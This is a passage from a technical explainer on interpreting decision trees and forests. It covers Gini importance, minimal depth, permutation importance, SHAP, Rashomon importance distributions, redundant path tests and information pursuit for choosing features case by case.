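2. Testing X<sub>1</sub> gives two equal groups. Where X<sub>1</sub> is false, every case is a "no" and the impurity is 0. Where it is true, the classes are equally common and the impurity is 0.5. The average is 0.25, so X<sub>1</sub> scores 0.125.
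3. Testing X<sub>2</sub> in the mixed group lowers the impurity there from 0.5 to 0. Half of the cases reach this test, so X<sub>2</sub> scores 0.25.

X<sub>1</sub> is tested first and scores half as much as the other feature, although both play the same role in the rule. The second test scores more because the first test has already removed the cases in which the second would make no difference.

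The gap grows quickly with more features. McTavish and colleagues generated data with twelve yes-or-no features and a class that is "yes" only if the first ten features are all "yes". They grew three trees on the same data with different random seeds. The trees were decision equivalent, but each feature's Gini importance varied widely from tree to tree, and some of the ten useful features scored almost as low as the two irrelevant ones.

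If the data are perfectly balanced, a tree for this rule is a chain of ten tests, and the jth test scores 2<sup>j−20</sup>, twice as much as the one before it. The last test accounts for about half of the total, 512 times as much as the first. A feature's score depends only on its place in the chain, which the random seed determines.

The effect also occurs outside artificial rules. Quinlan's tree for Saturday mornings tests outlook at the root, yet outlook has the lowest Gini importance of the three features the tree uses. All fourteen mornings reach the outlook test, which lowers the impurity by 0.116. Humidity and wind each remove an impurity of 0.48 from a group of five mornings, so each has an importance of (5/14) × 0.48 = 0.171.

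### When the best score at the root is reliable

Kazemitabar and colleagues worked out conditions under which the features that reduce impurity most at the root are the ones that matter. They studied predicting a number instead of a class, and used variance as the impurity. Their method, DStump, splits the cases at the midpoint of each feature separately, measures how far the impurity falls, and keeps the s features with the largest falls, without growing a whole tree.

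They proved that DStump finds the s relevant features with high probability if the features are independent and the outcome is a sum of separate effects, one for each relevant feature, plus noise. When the effects are linear and equally strong, the number of cases needed is proportional to s<sup>2</sup> log(p − s), where p is the total number of features. The best possible method needs a number proportional to s log(p − s), so with ten relevant features DStump needs about ten times as many cases, leaving constants aside.

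A sum of separate effects is a reasonable approximation for many outcomes, which helps explain why greedy trees so often have sensible features at the top. It doesn't describe the two coins, which affect the outcome only in combination. The proof also covers only each feature's own score at the root, so it doesn't support reading the order of later tests as a ranking.

### Minimal depth

A forest may contain thousands of trees, so nobody can read its order of tests directly. In *High-Dimensional Variable Selection for Survival Data*, Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues (2010) summarise the order by each feature's minimal depth, which in a single tree is the number of steps from the root to the nearest split on that feature. The feature at the root has a minimal depth of 0, and a feature that the tree never tests gets the depth of the whole tree. Averaging each feature's minimal depth over all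 the trees gives a ranking, lowest first.

For Quinlan's tree, outlook has a minimal depth of 0, humidity and wind have 1, and temperature has 2. Outlook ranks first by minimal depth but below humidity and wind by Gini importance.

The reasoning behind minimal depth is to suppose that, at every split on some feature, the program ignores the feature's value and sends each case left or right at random. A case misdirected at the root may end up in a distant part of the tree, where the prediction is likely to be wrong, while a case misdirected just above the leaves can only land in a neighbouring leaf, where less goes wrong. *ggRandomForests* (2016), which describes a software package for exploring forests, states the assumption that a feature with a low minimal depth separates large groups of cases and so has a large effect on the predictions.

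Ishwaran and colleagues also wanted a cut-off between important and unimportant features, so they calculated where a weak feature would appear by chance. At each split, the forest considers only m of the p features, chosen at random. A weak feature is among them with a probability of about m/p, and then has about a 1/m chance of winning, so it takes any given split with a probability of about 1/p. In a tree where every level is full, the probability that its first split comes at depth d is

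P(d) = (1 − 1/p)<sup>2<sup>d</sup> − 1</sup> × [1 − (1 − 1/p)<sup>2<sup>d</sup></sup>]

The first factor is the chance that none of the 2<sup>d</sup> − 1 splits above depth d uses the feature. The second is the chance that at least one of the 2<sup>d</sup> splits at depth d does. A feature counts as important if its average depth is below a threshold, which is the mean of this distribution.

The threshold stops working when there are too many features. For trees ten levels deep, the formula gives a mean of about 7.6 with 500 features and 9.8 with 10,000. (The paper puts these at roughly 7 and 9.) Since the maximum is 10, a threshold of 9.8 hardly separates anything. Such a tree has at most 1,023 splits, so a weak feature among 10,000 appears in only about one tree in ten. Ishwaran and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, and it is a serious problem in genetics, where a study may have thousands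 of genes and a few hundred patients.

*On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings* (Demaria, 2025) examines the opposite imbalance, in which datasets have far more cases than features and forests grow very deep trees. On Adult, which has 48,842 people and 15 features, the standard threshold was about 22 levels and kept 14 features, too many for the selection to be of much use. Demaria's adjusted threshold, which accounts for the ratio of cases to features, was about 4 levels and kept six.

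Another problem is that a feature can't split a node where it wasn't a candidate. *Random Forests for time-fixed and time-dependent predictors* (2023) therefore advises calculating minimal depth on a forest where every feature is a candidate at every split, and reading it together with the number of trees that use the feature. Without that number, a feature that a few trees happen to test early could look more important than one that nearly all trees test slightly later.

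Averaging over a forest removes one kind of arbitrariness. For "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>", about half of the trees start with each feature, so both get the same average minimal depth, about 0.5, as they should. Ishwaran and colleagues also expect averaging to reduce the effect of the rare cases where a useless feature splits high in a tree. But averaging doesn't help with the two coins and the hint. If the forest considers every feature at every split, the hint comes first in nearly every tree and gets a minimal depth close to 0, ahead of both coins. A forest that considers a random subset of features at each split would do better, because a coin can come first when the hint isn't available.

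Minimal depth and Gini importance are also biased towards features with many values, because the learner tends to pick those features for splits.

### Measures that ignore the order

Other measures use only a model's predictions. The easiest to understand is permutation importance, which Strobl and colleagues describe as the most advanced measure available in random forests. The program shuffles one feature's values among the cases, which breaks the feature's link with the class, and measures how much accuracy falls.

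If X<sub>1</sub> is shuffled in the "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>" example, the prediction is wrong only when X<sub>2</sub> is true and the new value of X<sub>1</sub> differs from the old one. This happens in 1/2 × 1/2 of cases, so accuracy falls by 25 percentage points. Shuffling X<sub>2</sub> lowers accuracy by the same amount, and both results also hold for the tree that tests X<sub>2</sub> first. In the coin example, shuffling the hint at the root of the eight-leaf tree changes none of the tree's predictions, so the feature at the root has an importance of zero. Shuffling either coin lowers accuracy by 50 points.

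SHAP, a more elaborate measure based on Shapley values from game theory, gives each feature a share of the difference between a case's prediction and the average prediction. Counting "yes" as 1, the average prediction here is 0.25. In a case where X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are both true, learning X<sub>1</sub> raises the expected prediction to 0.5, and then learning X<sub>2</sub> raises it to 1, so the features contribute 0.25 and 0.5. In the opposite order, their contributions are reversed. SHAP averages over both orders and gives each feature 0.375.

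In either order, the feature tested first contributes half as much as the feature tested second, just as in the calculation of Gini importance, but Gini importance uses only the order that the tree happens to have. McTavish and colleagues note that permutation importance and SHAP are the same for all decision-equivalent trees, because they depend only on the tree's prediction for each input.

Permutation importance ignores the order, but it has other problems. With the ten-feature rule, it correctly gives all ten useful features the same score and the two irrelevant ones zero. But the useful features score only 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percentage points, because "yes" cases are so rare that a model could always answer "no" and be right 99.9% of the time. Demaria prefers minimal depth for data with a rare class partly because measures based on errors can mislead there. Ishwaran and colleagues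 also object that the ranking depends on which measure of error the user picks.

A feature's importance is also harder to judge when other features carry similar information. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) discusses the classical approach of leaving a feature out, retraining and seeing whether the model gets worse. It may not get worse if a correlated feature can take over. In the breast cancer data, a learner that loses the radius of the nuclei still has their perimeter. If the retrained model did just as well, that would show that the learner can manage without the radius, but the original model could still have relied on it heavily.

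### Importance across many good models

Each of these scores describes only one model, and an equally accurate model may rely on different features. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same data about which features matter.

Looking at the whole Rashomon set helps, but the set can change greatly when the data are resampled. Donnelly and colleagues drew 500 resamples from one artificial dataset of 124 cases and found the Rashomon set for each. The smallest set had about ten models and the largest more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of the feature X<sub>2</sub> ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the set, so some good models didn't rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model does.

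Their solution, the Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID), combines the two sources of variation:

1. Draw many resamples of the data, with replacement.
2. Find the Rashomon set for each resample.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in every model in each set, using permutation importance or any other measure with a limited range.
4. For each value k, find the share of models in each set where the feature's importance is at most k, and average these shares over the resamples.

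For a feature j, with R as the Rashomon set of a resample, this gives

RID<sub>j</sub>(k) = average over resamples of |{models in R with importance of j ≤ k}| / |R|

The result is a distribution instead of a single score, so it shows, for example, how often the feature has no importance. Every resample has equal weight, however many models its set contains, and a model that is good for many resamples counts more often than one that is good for a few. Donnelly and colleagues used the method to look for genes that predict the amount of HIV in infected people's cells, and it pointed to one, LINC00486, that nobody had studied in connection with HIV.

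Inferring from good models which features matter in the real world requires assuming that models with nearly the right predictions also rely on nearly the right features. Donnelly and colleagues show that this assumption is realistic for several kinds of model, such as linear ones.

The order of tests matters again in step 4. The definition assumes that the members of a Rashomon set are different rules, but in practice the program counts trees. A rule that many trees can express is therefore counted many times, and so are the features it uses.

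McTavish and colleagues measured the resulting error on artificial data where they knew the answer. X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are both true in half of the cases. X<sub>3</sub> agrees with "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>" 95% of the time, and the class agrees with X<sub>3</sub> 95% of the time. The correct rule therefore uses only X<sub>3</sub>, and the other two have a true importance of zero. But a rule that uses several features can usually appear in more orders than a rule with a single test, so counting trees favours X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. The correction keeps one tree for each distinct rule. The table shows the average gap between the importance values in the distribution and the true value:

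| | X<sub>1</sub> | X<sub>2</sub> | X<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every tree | 0.120 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| Counting each rule once | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.182 |

The correction removes between a fifth and a quarter of the error for each feature. Most of the error remains, presumably because the sets still contain different rules that do use X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>.

On the COMPAS data, the corrected distribution put more weight on zero importance for age and juvenile crimes, and more weight on high importance for the number of prior offences. These shifts were statistically significant but small. The largest gap between the cumulative curves before and after the correction was about six percentage points. On these data, duplicated rules seem to distort the estimates of importance slightly, but not enough to reverse the overall result.

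### When the root doesn't matter to a decision

A feature can be important overall and irrelevant to a particular prediction. The root test is on every path because the tree has to start somewhere, and for many cases the answer makes no difference. Take this tree, whose features are all 0 or 1:

- Test X<sub>1</sub>.
  - If 0, test X<sub>2</sub>. If X<sub>2</sub> is 1, predict yes. If it is 0, test X<sub>3</sub>, and predict yes for 1 and no for 0.
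  - If 1, test X<sub>2</sub>. Predict yes for 1 and no for 0.

The prediction is "yes" if X<sub>2</sub> is 1, or if X<sub>1</sub> is 0 and X<sub>3</sub> is 1. When X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are both 1, the prediction is "yes" because X<sub>2</sub> is 1, and it would be the same if X<sub>1</sub> were 0. But the path for this case tests both features, so someone who reads the path as an explanation would wrongly count X<sub>1</sub> = 1 as part of the reason.

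X<sub>2</sub> = 1 is a sufficient reason for this prediction. In general, suppose a classifier assigns class c to a case with feature values v. A set of features S is a sufficient reason if every possible input that agrees with v on S also gets class c, and no feature can be dropped from S without losing this guarantee. A test on a path is redundant if the path's other features already contain a sufficient reason.

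Four of the five paths in the example contain a redundant test:

| Path | Prediction | Sufficient reason | Redundant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| X<sub>1</sub> = 0, X<sub>2</sub> = 1 | yes | X<sub>2</sub> = 1 | X<sub>1</sub> |
| X<sub>1</sub> = 0, X<sub>2</sub> = 0, X<sub>3</sub> = 1 | yes | X<sub>1</sub> = 0, X<sub>3</sub> = 1 | X<sub>2</sub> |
| X<sub>1</sub> = 0, X<sub>2</sub> = 0, X<sub>3</sub> = 0 | no | X<sub>2</sub> = 0, X<sub>3</sub> = 0 | X<sub>1</sub> |
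| X<sub>1</sub> = 1, X<sub>2</sub> = 1 | yes | X<sub>2</sub> = 1 | X<sub>1</sub> |
| X<sub>1</sub> = 1, X<sub>2</sub> = 0 | no | X<sub>1</sub> = 1, X<sub>2</sub> = 0 | none |

If all eight inputs are equally common, the measures compare as follows:

| | X<sub>1</sub> | X<sub>2</sub> | X<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the tree tests it | all | all | 1/4 |
| Cases where the sufficient reason includes it | 3/8 | 7/8 | 1/4 |
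| Gini importance | 0.031 | 0.313 | 0.125 |
| Permutation importance (points) | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

The tree tests X<sub>1</sub> in every case, but the result matters in only three out of eight. X<sub>1</sub>, at the root, and X<sub>3</sub>, at the bottom, have the same permutation importance.

A greedy learner would have started this tree with X<sub>2</sub>, which has the highest gain, and needed only four leaves. Even in that tree, the root test is redundant when X<sub>2</sub> is 0, X<sub>1</sub> is 0 and X<sub>3</sub> is 1, because the values of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> alone determine the answer.

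For some rules, every order of features produces a path with unnecessary tests. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove this with the rule "yes if at least one of m features is 1". Whichever feature comes first, a value of 1 ends the path with "yes", and a value of 0 leaves the same rule to apply to the other m − 1 features. Even in the smallest possible tree, the longest "yes" path therefore tests all m features, although the single feature that is 1 is a sufficient reason for the answer.

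Quinlan's tree is one of the exceptions, because neither the outlook test nor the second test can be dropped from any of its paths. Izza and colleagues show that a tree without redundancy must correspond to a restricted kind of formula, in which the conditions for each class are as short as possible and no two overlap. They expect few learned trees to meet this requirement.

### How common redundant tests are

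Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) is a commercial tool for learning optimal trees, which they limited to six levels, and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) is an older greedy learner. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant feature. These paths covered an average of 20.1% of all possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI, rising to 89% and 98% in the worst trees. The share of real people or patients on such paths could be higher or lower, because these figures are for possible inputs, not actual cases.

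The share of redundant features, averaged over the affected paths of each tree, ranged from 16% to 65%. In shallow trees, this often means one unnecessary feature out of five or six, which a reader could tolerate. In deep trees, paths can be much longer than necessary. On a thyroid dataset, ITI produced a path of length 40 for which five or six features were enough to fix the prediction. Some of the extra length may be repetition, because ITI often tests the same feature several times along a path.

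Even optimal trees can test redundant features. In examples from papers on optimal sparse trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained redundant features. One of these trees classifies tic-tac-toe boards. It first tests whether there is an X in the middle square, and then tests the four corners on its longest path. For one board, the path has five tests, but an X in the top-right corner and another in the bottom-right corner are enough to fix the prediction. The other three tests are redundant, including the one at the root.

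A sufficient reason explains what the tree does, and the tree only approximates the game of tic-tac-toe. Two corners can therefore be a sufficient reason for the tree's decision even though they don't decide a real game.

### Finding a sufficient reason

Izza and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that starts with all the features on the path and tries to drop them one at a time. After dropping a feature, it goes through the tree again, following every branch at tests on that feature, to check whether it can reach a leaf with a different prediction. If it can, the feature is necessary and the algorithm puts it back.

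For the case with X<sub>1</sub> = 1 and X<sub>2</sub> = 1, the algorithm first drops X<sub>1</sub> and follows both branches from the root. With X<sub>2</sub> = 1, both lead to "yes", so X<sub>1</sub> stays out. The algorithm then drops X<sub>2</sub> as well and can now reach a "no", so it puts X<sub>2</sub> back, leaving X<sub>2</sub> = 1 as the reason.

The running time is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. Removing the redundancy from a whole tree took 0.06 seconds on average for IAI, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree. For the deeper ITI trees, it took 0.29 seconds.

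A path can have several sufficient reasons, and the order in which the algorithm tries to drop features determines which one it finds. In the experiments, one path of ten tests had 39 sufficient reasons, each with two to four features. The algorithm guarantees only that the reason it finds has no superfluous features, and finding the shortest reason is NP-hard.

Later work has looked for short explanations of the whole tree at once. In the order-free formula of McTavish and colleagues, any condition that a case meets can explain it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that an algorithm can get non-redundant explanations from the tree in polynomial time, so these explanations don't require the formula.

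### Is the path wrong?

A defender of decision trees can reply that the path accurately records what the procedure did, including that it tested X<sub>1</sub> first. The path is also logically correct, since its conditions guarantee the prediction, as Izza and colleagues' definitions state. It just contains more conditions than necessary.

This reply is right about the procedure. If each test is a blood sample or a scan, a hospital needs the path to know why a patient had to undergo it. A sufficient reason can even include a feature that the tree never tested. When X<sub>1</sub> = 0, X<sub>2</sub> = 1 and X<sub>3</sub> = 1, the values of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> are a sufficient reason for "yes", but the tree stops before it tests X<sub>3</sub>. To avoid this, Izza and colleagues limit their reasons to features on the path.

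The reply is weaker when someone asks what the result depended on. Izza and colleagues stress the danger that a doctor who reads an unnecessary condition on the path may pay attention to the wrong symptom. A person who wants a different result may try to change a value that makes no difference. For that person, Izza and colleagues define a contrastive explanation, a smallest set of features whose values would have to change to alter the prediction. In the case with X<sub>1</sub> = 1 and X<sub>2</sub> = 1, that set contains only X<sub>2</sub>.

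Software could serve all of these readers by printing the path in its original order and marking the redundant tests. Finding one sufficient reason took at most about three milliseconds on average for the IAI trees.

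## Can the next test be chosen separately for each case?

An ordinary decision tree fixes every possible order of tests during training. The learning algorithm chooses each test based on a group of training cases, and a new case can only follow one of the resulting paths. A program can also choose each test for the case at hand, using the answers it already has. It can then account for things that most trees ignore, such as a doubtful answer or an expensive test.

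### Information pursuit

Information pursuit, the method that sorted news items with about 199 questions each, applies ID3's greedy rule to one case at a time. Geman and Jedynak introduced it in 1996 to track roads in satellite images. The user supplies a list of questions that people can understand, such as "Does the bird have a yellow belly?" If Y is the class and q(X) is the answer to question q for a case X, the program asks

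q<sub>1</sub> = the question with the highest I(q(X); Y)

q<sub>k+1</sub> = the question with the highest I(q(X); Y | the first k answers)

where I is mutual information, another name for information gain. The program stops when no remaining question has a gain above a small threshold. If the answers nearly always determine the class, it can instead stop once one class reaches a set probability, such as 99%.

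Take sixteen birds of three invented species, and three yes-or-no questions about them:

| Species | Birds | With a crest | With striped wings | With a long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy is 1.561 bits. Asking about the crest gives two groups of eight, each with six birds of one species and two of another. That leaves 0.811 bits, so the gain is 0.750. Asking about stripes gives nine striped birds (six A, three B) and seven plain ones (three B, four C), which leaves 0.948 bits, a gain of 0.614. The tail has the same gain as the stripes. The crest therefore comes first, and the next question depends on the answer:

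| Crest? | Birds left | Gain of stripes (bits) | Gain of tail (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 A, 2 C | 0.811 | 0.204 |
| No | 6 B, 2 C | 0.204 | 0.811 |

If the bird has a crest, the program asks about stripes next, and otherwise it asks about the tail. In both cases the answer identifies the species, so the remaining question would add no information and the program stops. A user who accepted 75% certainty could have stopped after the question about the crest.

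The first question is the same for every bird. In full, the procedure is a tree with three tests and four leaves, and ID3 would grow the same tree from these birds. With longer chains the tree still exists in principle, but it is too large to print. Nineteen yes-or-no answers have 524,288 possible combinations, and 199 answers have about 8 × 10<sup>59</sup>, although most of those combinations never occur.

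For each case, the user gets the chain of questions and answers, with the class probabilities after each answer. This chain, rather than a tree, is the explanation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues show one for a handwritten 6, where each answer gives the pixels in a 3-by-3-pixel patch. The first patch, near the centre, contains part of a vertical stroke, and most of the probability moves to 1. The next, about three pixels lower, contains a horizontal stroke, which leaves 2, 3, 6 and 8 as the likely digits. After four patches, the program assigns a probability of more than 90% to 6.

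### Estimating the gain when no training case matches

ID3 estimates a gain by counting training cases. That stops working in a long chain of questions, because soon no training case has the same answers as the new one. The bird dataset in these experiments has 11,788 photographs, so fourteen questions that each halved the group would leave less than one photograph on average.

In their 2022 paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues dealt with this by training a generative model, which is a model of how answers and classes occur together. It has a hidden variable z that stands for whatever else makes the answers vary together, such as the lighting in a photograph. Given the class and z, the model treats the answers as independent of each other. (Earlier versions of information pursuit assumed independence given the class alone, which is seldom realistic.) To choose a question, the program goes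 through these steps:

1. Draw many values of z that fit the answers so far. The program does this by moving z repeatedly in small steps towards more probable values, with some random noise added.
2. For each remaining question, average the model's predictions over those values. This gives the probability of each answer together with each class.
3. Calculate every question's gain from these probabilities, and ask the question with the highest.
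4. Update the class probabilities with the answer, and start again.

The model can assign a probability to a combination of answers that nobody has recorded, so it can handle long chains. But the method is slow to compute. Running it once over the test set of handwritten digits takes a few weeks.

### Training a network to choose the question

A generative model has to learn how all the answers depend on each other, but the program only needs to know which question is best. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, therefore train a network to output that question directly. They use two networks. The querier takes the questions and answers so far and picks the next question. The predictor takes a set of questions and answers and gives a probability for each class. One training step works like this:

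1. Take a training case and reveal the answers to a random number of questions.
2. Let the querier pick one more question, and add its answer.
3. Let the predictor calculate the class probabilities from all these answers.
4. Calculate the loss, −log P(correct class), and adjust both networks to lower it.

The loss doesn't mention information gain, yet the best possible querier follows the order of information pursuit. For a given set of earlier answers s, the predictor does best if it gives the true class probabilities. Its average loss after question q is then the entropy that remains:

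H(Y | q(X), s) = H(Y | s) − I(q(X); Y | s)

H(Y | s) is the same whichever question comes next, so the question with the lowest loss has the highest gain. For a crested bird, the loss is 0.811 − 0.811 = 0 bits if the querier picks stripes and 0.811 − 0.204 = 0.607 bits if it picks the tail.

The derivation also shows that the method is greedy. The loss depends on the prediction after one more answer, so training does not reward the querier for a question that is useful only when another follows it.

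The proof applies only to ideal networks and to sets of earlier answers that can come up in training. With hundreds of questions, there are too many such sets to cover evenly, and most would never arise in use. Training therefore starts with random sets and then switches to those the current querier would produce, and this switch improved the chains on most datasets. On the digits, a trained querier needed 0.11 seconds per question, while the generative method needed about 47.

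### How many questions, and how accurate?

The 2022 and 2023 papers used the same kinds of question for three tasks: patches of the image for recognizing handwritten digits, 312 visible attributes for identifying 200 species of birds, and the presence of each of 1,000 words for sorting news into ten topics.

| | Digits | Birds | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions available | 676 | 312 | 1,000 |
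| Generative version: questions asked | 5.2 | 14.7 | 199.3 |
| Generative version: accuracy | 96.8% | 76.7% | 71.2% |
| Variational version: questions asked | 6.3 | 18.8 | 195.9 |
| Variational version: accuracy | 97.1% | 75.2% | 67.2% |
| CART tree on the same questions: accuracy | 90.2% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Black-box model on the full input: accuracy | 99.8% | 82.7% | 86.5% |

(The stopping rules differed, so small differences in the counts mean little.)

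Both versions beat the ordinary tree on every task, by four to eight percentage points. They compare less well with the black-box models, especially on news. Stopping early explains only a small part of that gap. Given the answers to all 1,000 questions, the variational predictor gained four points in accuracy, reaching 71.2%, but was still 15 points behind a language model that read the text. The answers record only which words occur, so no way of choosing among the questions can recover the word order.

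The number of questions also depends on how many pixels each one reveals. The generative version needed 21.1 questions per digit with single-pixel patches and only 4.6 with four-by-four patches, but the shorter chain used more of the image, 54.7 pixels instead of 21.1.

A chain of almost 200 questions is hard to see as a concise explanation of a news topic. An extended headline contains on average 8.6 of the 1,000 words, so nearly every answer is "no". Chattopadhyay and colleagues' printed example took 125 questions, but they show only the 20 that changed the probabilities most. This is sensible, but the reader sees a selection made afterwards, by a different criterion from the one used to choose the questions.

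### Medical questions and doubtful answers

Medicine is an obvious use, since doctors already ask one question at a time. In the 2023 experiments, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried the variational method on artificial patients, each with one of 200 diseases and some of 328 possible symptoms. After 20 questions, the method's diagnosis was correct in 68% of cases, compared with about 55% for two earlier methods. On two datasets of real patients, each with about 500 training cases, a generative method did slightly better, as the team had expected for small datasets.

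Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *IP-CRR*, classify reports on chest X-rays. A patient can usually answer a question about a symptom, but many of the facts that would help classify a report are not in its text. To build their list of questions, the researchers extracted some 590,000 statements from more than 220,000 reports, grouped similar ones and kept 520 typical facts, such as "moderate size hiatal hernia". Flan-T5-large, a fairly small and by now old language model, then compared each report with each fact and answered "yes", "no" or "unknown". The querier and predictor learned from all three kinds of answer.

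Ge and colleagues tested the system on six findings and measured average precision, which is 1 if every report with the finding ranks above every report without it. For lung opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), the score was almost 0.95 after 30 questions and 0.97 after 100. A black-box language model that they fully retrained for the task reached 0.98. For calcium deposits in the aorta, the system scored only 0.58, even with the answers to all 520 questions, while the black box reached 0.99. A better question order couldn't have raised the system's score, because the answers didn't contain enough information.

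When asked directly whether a report showed a lung opacity, Flan-T5-large scored 0.53. A small network trained to make the same judgment from Flan-T5-large's answers to the 520 narrow questions scored 0.97. Part of the difference must come from the training, since the direct version had none. Radiologists did not answer the 520 questions themselves because there were too many reports and questions to label by hand.

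A wrong answer does more damage when it also affects which questions are asked next. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* deals with images, where one network answers the questions and the querier chooses which ones to ask. If no lymph node is visible in a scan, the answering network still outputs "yes" or "no" when asked whether the node looks abnormal. The querier has learned that this is a good question for patients in general and has no information that would make it skip the question for this patient.

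In an example from breast ultrasound, plain variational information pursuit starts well, then selects two questions whose answers are very uncertain and wrong, and finally classifies a malignant tumour as benign. The paper tries two remedies. One hides an answer from the predictor if the answer's uncertainty is above a threshold. The other, which worked better, gives the querier the uncertainty of every possible answer in advance and penalizes it during training for choosing a question that the answering network gets wrong.

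On images of skin lesions with 38 possible questions, the penalty version was right 90.4% of the time after an average of 23.5 questions. The plain method was right 81.2% of the time using all 38 answers. A version that used only correct answers, which would be impossible in practice, was right 92.3% of the time. So on these images, leaving out bad answers gave higher accuracy than using every answer.

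The gain looks less certain in the paper's own breakdown. The penalty version also had a new stopping rule. With neither change, accuracy was 82.2%. With only the stopping rule it was 84.7%, with only the penalty 81.3%, and with both 90.4%, give or take almost four points between runs. It isn't clear why the changes help so much more together than separately. On breast ultrasound, the program asked an average of 6.96 of the seven available questions, so it skipped almost none. The penalty also requires training images labelled with the correct answer to every question, which many hospitals won't have.

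### When tests have a price

Counting questions treats them all as equally expensive, but asking a patient's age costs almost nothing and an MRI scan costs a great deal. A simple way to bring price into a greedy method is to divide each gain by the cost of the test:

score(q) = I(q(X); Y | answers so far) / cost(q)

Suppose that checking for a crest takes 2 units of effort, because somebody has to catch the bird, and each of the other checks takes 1. The crest then scores 0.375, while the stripes and the tail score 0.614 each, so the crest no longer comes first, even though the birds are the same.

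Choosing the test with the highest information gain per unit of cost can waste money. Suppose two classes are equally common. A cheap test costs 1 and agrees with the class 70% of the time, and an expensive test costs 10 and always reveals the class. The cheap test gains 0.119 bits per unit of cost and the expensive one gains 0.100, so the cheap test comes first. If the user needs certainty, the expensive test is still necessary afterwards, and the total cost is 11 instead of 10.

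McTavish and colleagues start from a finished tree and look for a cheaper order of tests that keeps all its decisions. If each feature in the earlier rule "X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>" is true half the time, and X<sub>1</sub> costs 1 to test and X<sub>2</sub> costs 10, then starting with X<sub>2</sub> costs 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 on average, while starting with X<sub>1</sub> costs 1 + 5 = 6. Both trees make the same predictions, so a hospital that starts with X<sub>2</sub> wastes more than 40% of what it spends on these tests.

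With more features, the best purchase depends on what is already known, and there are too many possibilities to work through by hand. McTavish and colleagues therefore use Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error how good each action is in each state. Here a state is the set of known feature values, and an action is the purchase of one more feature. A practice run uses a random training case and goes like this:

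1. Start with nothing known. Half the time, buy a random feature of the tree, and otherwise buy the one with the highest estimated value.
2. Subtract the cost of the feature. Other thresholds on a feature already bought are free, since a known age answers every question about age.
3. If the known values contain a sufficient reason for the tree's prediction, add a reward equal to the cost of all the features together and stop. If not, buy again.
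4. After each purchase, move the estimate for that state and action a tenth of the way towards the reward plus 0.9 times the best estimate for the next state.

A full table of estimates would need 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> entries for the largest dataset, so the program stores only the states it visits. It starts from the costs of following the tree as drawn and improves on them in 10,000 practice runs.

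McTavish and colleagues gave every feature a random whole-number cost from 1 to 10. They grew 50 trees, each with at most three tests on a path, from resampled versions of each dataset. On all four main datasets, testing features in the learned order cost less on average than following the tree, and much less than acquiring every feature the tree uses. The paper shows these savings in a bar chart, without percentages. The learned order also cost less on the additional datasets, except one where the tree had only one test, so there was nothing to reorder.

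Some of the saving comes from stopping as soon as the known values settle the prediction, and a simpler method can do that too. This method, described in an appendix, always buys the cheapest unknown feature until it has a sufficient reason. It was sometimes much better than following the tree, but sometimes almost as expensive as buying everything.

Reordering the tests saves less when the learner already took cost into account while growing the tree, but it can still save something. In a few cases, Q-learning found a cheaper order even for trees that another program had proved to be cost-optimal. This is possible because the proof covers only trees up to a certain size, and a larger tree can make the same decisions for less money. A doctor could then have a small tree to read and a different, larger procedure for choosing each test. The hospital would no longer run the tests in the order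 the small tree shows.

### Looking further than the next answer

Researchers call the general problem dynamic feature selection or active feature acquisition. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) describes the standard approach as scoring every unknown feature given the known ones, acquiring the one with the highest score, and repeating. Methods differ in how they compute the score. Information pursuit uses the gain, while reinforcement learning methods such as Q-learning use a network's estimate of long-term reward.

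The score also depends on the purpose of the questions. *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares information gain with a score that measures how much closer a new feature brings the prediction to that of a reference model with access to all the features. Suppose the current prediction is 50:50, a new feature would move it to 95:5, and the reference model gives 60:40. The new value reduces uncertainty by 0.71 bits, but it makes the prediction worse by 0.77 bits when measured against the reference model. The two scores agree when the known features already contain nearly all the information the reference model would use.

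Any method that scores one answer at a time has the weakness of greedy trees, so information pursuit would choose the weak hint before either coin. The generative version has a partial safeguard, because it stops only if the gains stay low for several more questions. This is enough when there are only three questions, because the program selects one coin when no remaining question scores higher, and the other coin then provides 0.97 bits of information. The safeguard would seldom help if the list contained hundreds of useless questions.

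In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues called it an open problem how close information pursuit comes to the shortest possible chains. They proved that in the special case where the list contains every possible yes-or-no question about the class, the average number of questions is less than one above the minimum. A list of 312 bird attributes contains far fewer questions than that, so the result does not cover it.

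*Information Templates* (Huang, Dinh and Oliva, 2025) proposes a non-greedy method that first learns a small library of templates, which are sets of features that are informative together, and then uses the library to guide each acquisition. For the coins, the obvious template would be the pair. Choosing among a few templates is easier than choosing among all possible sequences of features. The paper reports better results than existing methods on artificial and real data, with lower feature acquisition costs and less computation.

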